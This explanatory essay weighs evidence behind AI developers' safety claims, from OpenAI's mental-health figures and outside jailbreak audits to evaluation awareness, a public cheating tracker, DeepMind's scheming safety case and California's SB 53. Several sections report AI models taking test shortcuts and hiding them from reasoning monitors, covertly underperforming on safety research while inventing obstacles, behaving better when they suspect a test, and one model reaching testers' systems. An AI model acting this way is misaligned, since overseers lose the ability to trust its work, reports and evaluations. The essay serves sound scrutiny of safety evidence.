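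OpenAI's scores are consistent with this effect. Failures fell by 90% and 95% on its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance, but by 44% and 47% on two older self-harm tests. The older tests were also meant to be difficult, but OpenAI had not built them around the faults of the August model. The smaller figures are probably a better guide to how much the model improved, at least on self-harm. Some scores in the addendum got slightly worse, such as the one for extremism, which fell from 0.933 to 0.925.

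The clinicians' grades are the best evidence in the announcement, because people with relevant training judged more than 1,800 replies. They agreed with one another on only 71–77% of the replies, but random disagreement usually makes a real improvement look smaller. Suppose bad replies fall from 40% to 10%, a 75% reduction, and each clinician independently misjudges 15% of replies. Two clinicians will then agree about 75% of the time, and they will measure a fall from 43% to 22%, a reduction of only 49%.

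A bias shared by the graders would be more serious. Some clinicians in OpenAI's network wrote ideal replies for the company, and those who did may favour a model trained to write the same way. OpenAI did not say whether the graders knew which model wrote each reply.

### Steven Adler's demand for evidence over time

Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety at OpenAI, responded in a New York Times essay, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted in shortened form as *Moral hazard*. Two weeks before the announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company had "mitigated" ChatGPT's serious mental health issues and would allow erotic content for verified adults. Adler wanted proof and, in a passage quoted by Deepfake Watch, objected that OpenAI had published the prevalence of problems such as psychosis "without comparison to rates from the past few months".

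Adler had reason to doubt the company's assurances. In spring 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew a version of ChatGPT that reinforced users' delusions. It later admitted that it had not tested for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Adler says such a test costs less than $10 in computing power.

He suggests regular public reports, perhaps quarterly, like those YouTube and Meta publish on other kinds of safety data. They would help, but the share of users in distress is the wrong figure to judge the chatbot by, because it could rise if more vulnerable people start using ChatGPT or if OpenAI gets better at detecting them. The rate of bad replies is more informative. OpenAI did compare that rate over time, but only as a percentage change between two versions, and it warned that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. It could solve this by regrading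 a sample of old conversations, as Pinterest sometimes does with old posts.

OpenAI dropped the plan for erotic content in March 2026. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that investors and internal teams were worried about the safety measures, and that ChatGPT's age prediction had an error rate above 10%. This shows that OpenAI's safeguards were not ready for that product, but not that Altman was wrong about mental health, since the reported concerns were largely about minors and illegal images. In May 2026, OpenAI made another announcement about sensitive conversations, again relying on its own internal testing.

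### Was GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o?

The Center for Countering Digital Hate sent 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse to both GPT-5 and GPT-4o. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that GPT-5 gave 63 harmful replies (53%) and GPT-4o gave 52 (43%). The newer model did worse, though OpenAI had promoted its new approach to safety.

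The difference of 11 replies is weak evidence. If the two models were equally likely to give a harmful reply, and the replies were independent, a gap at least that large would occur about 16% of the time. The group used the same prompts for both models, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison could give a clearer answer.

In the other main result, GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue in 99% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. That difference is far too large to be chance. Whether the encouragement is harmful depends on what the model offers to do next, since it would be dangerous to plan a stricter diet but not to help find a doctor.

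The campaign group's report appeared in October 2025, so the group probably tested GPT-5 before OpenAI updated it on 3 October. If so, the results can't refute OpenAI's claim about the update. OpenAI's own figures weakly suggest that the group was right about the earlier version. On hard self-harm cases, the updated model gave 52% fewer unwanted replies than GPT-4o, but 61% fewer than the August version of GPT-5. If those figures were comparable, for every 100 unwanted replies from GPT-4o there would be 48 from the updated model and about 123 from the August version. The comparison is rough, because the graders differed and the cases may have too, but part of the improvement OpenAI announced in October may have just reversed a decline in August.

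### The same model in the app and through the API

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested both models in long conversations, which are closer to the cases that worried Adler. They had another AI model play a user drifting into delusion or conspiracy theories, in 14 scenarios of 20 turns each. Research assistants pasted the messages into the ChatGPT app, and the team repeated the scenarios through the API, for a total of 56 conversations. Two people graded every reply for four harmful behaviours, such as treating a delusion as true, and four helpful ones, such as suggesting outside help.

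In the app, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5. This supports the claim that OpenAI had improved its product, though GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn. In one conversation, the simulated user claimed to be in an ambulance and then at the hospital, and GPT-5 responded positively without questioning how the person could still be typing.

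GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, and it suggested outside help only one fortieth as often. GPT-5 did somewhat better through the API than in the app. Anyone who tested only the API would have greatly overestimated how much the two models differed for people using the app.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from early October 2025 with results from mid-August for the same scenarios. In August, GPT-5 had shown about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October the ratio had reversed, though the API still used the same model name. The researchers rightly take this as a warning that a test can go out of date within weeks. The dates also match OpenAI's update. If the API received that update too, the reversal is some of the best outside evidence that the update made a large difference, though it isn't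 completely independent because the researchers used GPT-5 to grade this comparison.

The study has only 14 scenarios, and its two human graders agreed only moderately. Its simulated user may also behave differently from real people in distress. When British psychologists tested ChatGPT-5 that autumn, they still found serious faults. It gave unsafe advice and did not challenge harmful statements, according to OECD's *ChatGPT-5 Provides Unsafe Mental Health Advice, UK Study Finds* (2025).

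### Tests of four chatbots in 2026

Researchers at McGill University in Canada tested newer models in *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026). They used an AI model to act as a determined attacker, starting with a harmless question and gradually working towards a forbidden request, such as one for material that encourages a child to self-harm. Another model, from an outside company, judged the replies. An attack counted as successful only if the chatbot did not refuse and its answer was both convincing and specific.

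Of 420 attacks, 145 succeeded, or 35%, but the products differed enormously:

| Product | Attacks that succeeded through the API | Attacks that succeeded in the app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 62% | 67% |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 62% | 38% |
| Meta AI | No public API | 5% |

Anthropic's Claude resisted nearly all attacks in both forms, and only 2% succeeded against its API. Google's Gemini is most relevant to claims of progress, because the researchers also tested a newer release and found no improvement.

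ChatGPT's lower figure in the app may come from OpenAI's extra safeguards, but the app also used different models from the one the researchers tested through the API. Results also varied by language. Through the API, 77% of attacks on one Gemini model succeeded in English and 47% in French, so a developer that tests mainly in one language may get a misleading result.

With about 60 attacks on each system, the difference between Gemini's 62% and 67% is about three attacks. The gap between Gemini and Claude is far too large to be due to chance. Steel and colleagues did not test how the chatbots respond to people who aren't trying to get around the safeguards, so the percentages don't measure how often ordinary users receive harmful replies. Steel and colleagues also argue for Canadian legislation that would cover chatbots.

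### A training run that only looked like progress

A developer can also mislead itself. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers read this text to look for misconduct. One common kind is a shortcut, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers.

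In October 2026 Google described a training run in which it accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The account accompanied *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which introduced Google's safety work on its new model.

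Training strengthens whatever earns a higher score. A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them, and omitting them may be easier to learn. A company that measured only the reasoning could truthfully have announced a large improvement. Google found the problem because it also checked what the model did, and it cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

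If a developer reports only that its model's rate of misconduct has fallen, outsiders need to know how it detected the misconduct. If the detector reads the model's reasoning, the developer should also report a check of the finished work and confirm that it did not use the detector's results to train the model. Otherwise, the model may have learned to avoid detection without behaving better, much as a platform can show an auditor the wording that scores best.

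### When a model suspects a test

AI models can behave differently when they detect a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

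Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects half of all tests, testers will measure a misbehavior rate of 5.5%. If the next version has the same two rates but suspects 96% of tests, they will measure 1.4%. The developer could then announce a 75% reduction in misbehavior, but in real use, where the model rarely suspects a test, it would still misbehave almost 10% of the time.

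*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. The finding doesn't show how much this awareness changes the behaviour of Mythos 5.2. Considering that something might be a test is also weaker than believing it is one, and a model that has the same suspicion during real work may behave equally well there. The 96% figure is therefore a good reason to trust favourable test results less, but it isn't evidence that the model is dangerous.

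Testers can't rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites earlier AISI tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. Apollo Research (2026) expects the problem to become harder to detect as models become more capable.

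Testers can make tests more realistic, for example by replaying tasks from real use. They can also repeat a test with the model's awareness of being tested reduced, as Apollo did, and publish both results. Much worse behaviour in the repeated test would show that the ordinary score is too optimistic. Unwanted behaviour in a test is still strong evidence, because awareness of being tested would more likely improve a model's behaviour than worsen it.

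### System cards and a public tracker

System cards are often long and detailed. For example, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing and on whether the model noticed tests or deliberately underperformed. But each developer chooses its own tests and usually compares a new model with its own earlier ones. Readers therefore can't tell which of two companies' models is safer by comparing their system cards.

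In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which runs the same 25 scenarios on models from different companies and publishes how often each model cheats, so that the models can be compared.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
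| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. If the 25 scenarios have equal weight, a model that always cheats in one and never in the others will score 4%. The gap between the first two models could therefore come from a single scenario, and a different choice of scenarios might reverse their order. Grok's score reflects more widespread cheating, because a model has to cheat in at least 13 scenarios to reach 50.9%.

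Test awareness can also affect the tracker's scores. A model could get a low score because it rarely cheats or because it is good at recognising Gray Swan's scenarios as tests. The tracker may also miss some cheating. AISI describes its own counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts. In one AISI test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model tried to reach the testers' own systems from an outside server and set off a security alert.

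To place well in a public ranking, developers may start training their models on scenarios similar to those in the test. Gray Swan could keep some scenarios secret and replace them regularly. If a model did much better on the published scenarios than on the secret ones, outsiders would know that its developer had prepared it for the test.

### When a company publishes bad news about itself

On 4 November 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, a report on its GPT-6 Astra model. Staff had noticed that the model sometimes abandoned working solutions or invented obstacles when they asked it to help with safety research. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks and changed only the stated purpose. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when told the work was capabilities research, and about 10% when told it was safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6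 Sol, had shown essentially no gap.

OpenAI had little to gain from inventing this result, so it is more believable than a favourable figure from the same company. OpenAI also admits in the report that its monitors mostly missed the behaviour and that it did not find the exact cause. Its explanation deserves more caution because, though plausible, it is the most flattering one available. OpenAI links the drop to the model's ethical doubts and argues that an open refusal would have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitors.

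One honest disclosure doesn't make a company's other claims true. A company may publish a problem because it expects staff to leak it, or because admitting a small problem makes its good news more convincing. Outsiders also don't know which other problems the company found but didn't publish. For the same reason, they can't conclude that a company that reports nothing has found a problem.

The finding also gives some reason to doubt other safety figures. If a model can quietly do worse work on safety research, it might also write weaker safety tests or grade them carelessly. OpenAI used AI models to grade the tests in its 2025 addendum, and developers now use them for much of their research. A developer that uses AI for safety research or testing should have people check a random sample of the work.

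### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety argument

AI developers have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. The argument had two steps:

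1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model needs both situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) and the stealth of a highly skilled human.
2. In tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by six outsiders, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They had little contact with Google DeepMind and no access to unpublished evidence. They praised the company for publishing a clear argument but found serious gaps. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", and it limited the case to "internal deployment" without explaining whether that meant one research team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide whether to release the model.

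The reviewers' most important objection is to the first step. Google DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm, so a model would need similar skill. The reviewers found only a short analogy to support this, and they offered two counterexamples that involved no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million.

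The second example is weaker than the first because the reviewers set the threshold for severe harm from financial losses at $1 billion. Both were also accidents, whereas the safety case is about a model that causes harm on purpose. But the CrowdStrike incident shows that one bad change can get through ordinary checks and do enormous damage. A model that could make such a change deliberately might not need exceptional stealth, so Google DeepMind needs better evidence for the first step of its argument.

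### How much assurance an audit gives

The reviewers could test the argument, but they had to take Google DeepMind's test results on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make such differences clear. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At the highest level, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

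The paper recommends the first level, which it calls the peak of current practice, as a baseline for the most capable AI systems. It sets the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors would get more confidential information and examine the company's practices as a whole. Levels three and four are not yet feasible. In its October 2026 review of OpenAI's internal monitoring, METR found weaknesses that outsiders could not have seen without deeper access.

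An auditor with enough access could check OpenAI's claim about mental health by drawing a random sample of conversations from before and after the update, removing the model names and having independent clinicians grade the replies. This would settle most of the questions about definitions, test sets and baselines. The result would apply only to the versions of ChatGPT tested. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, which could happen within days of a change to the model.

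Adler is one of the paper's many authors. Several others work for organisations that assess AI systems and might gain from a larger market for audits. The paper does address auditors' incentives, calling for them to disclose their financial ties and for research into ways of paying them that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

### California's law on false statements

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes some false safety claims by AI developers illegal. Developers of the most capable models may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage that risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the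 circumstances.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped with biological weapons or escaped its developer's control. A false claim about a model's replies to suicidal users would normally fall outside this definition, however many people it affected. States would have to challenge such a claim under general consumer protection law, as New Mexico did with Meta.

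Only California's attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties, which apply to large developers and can reach $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of any such developer's annual revenue. It is unclear whether the attorney general has yet used the law against a developer's statement. To prove a violation, the state would need evidence that a claim was false, and most of that evidence is inside the company. An early version of the bill would have required third parties to verify companies' safety claims from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement, according to a comment quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #14*.
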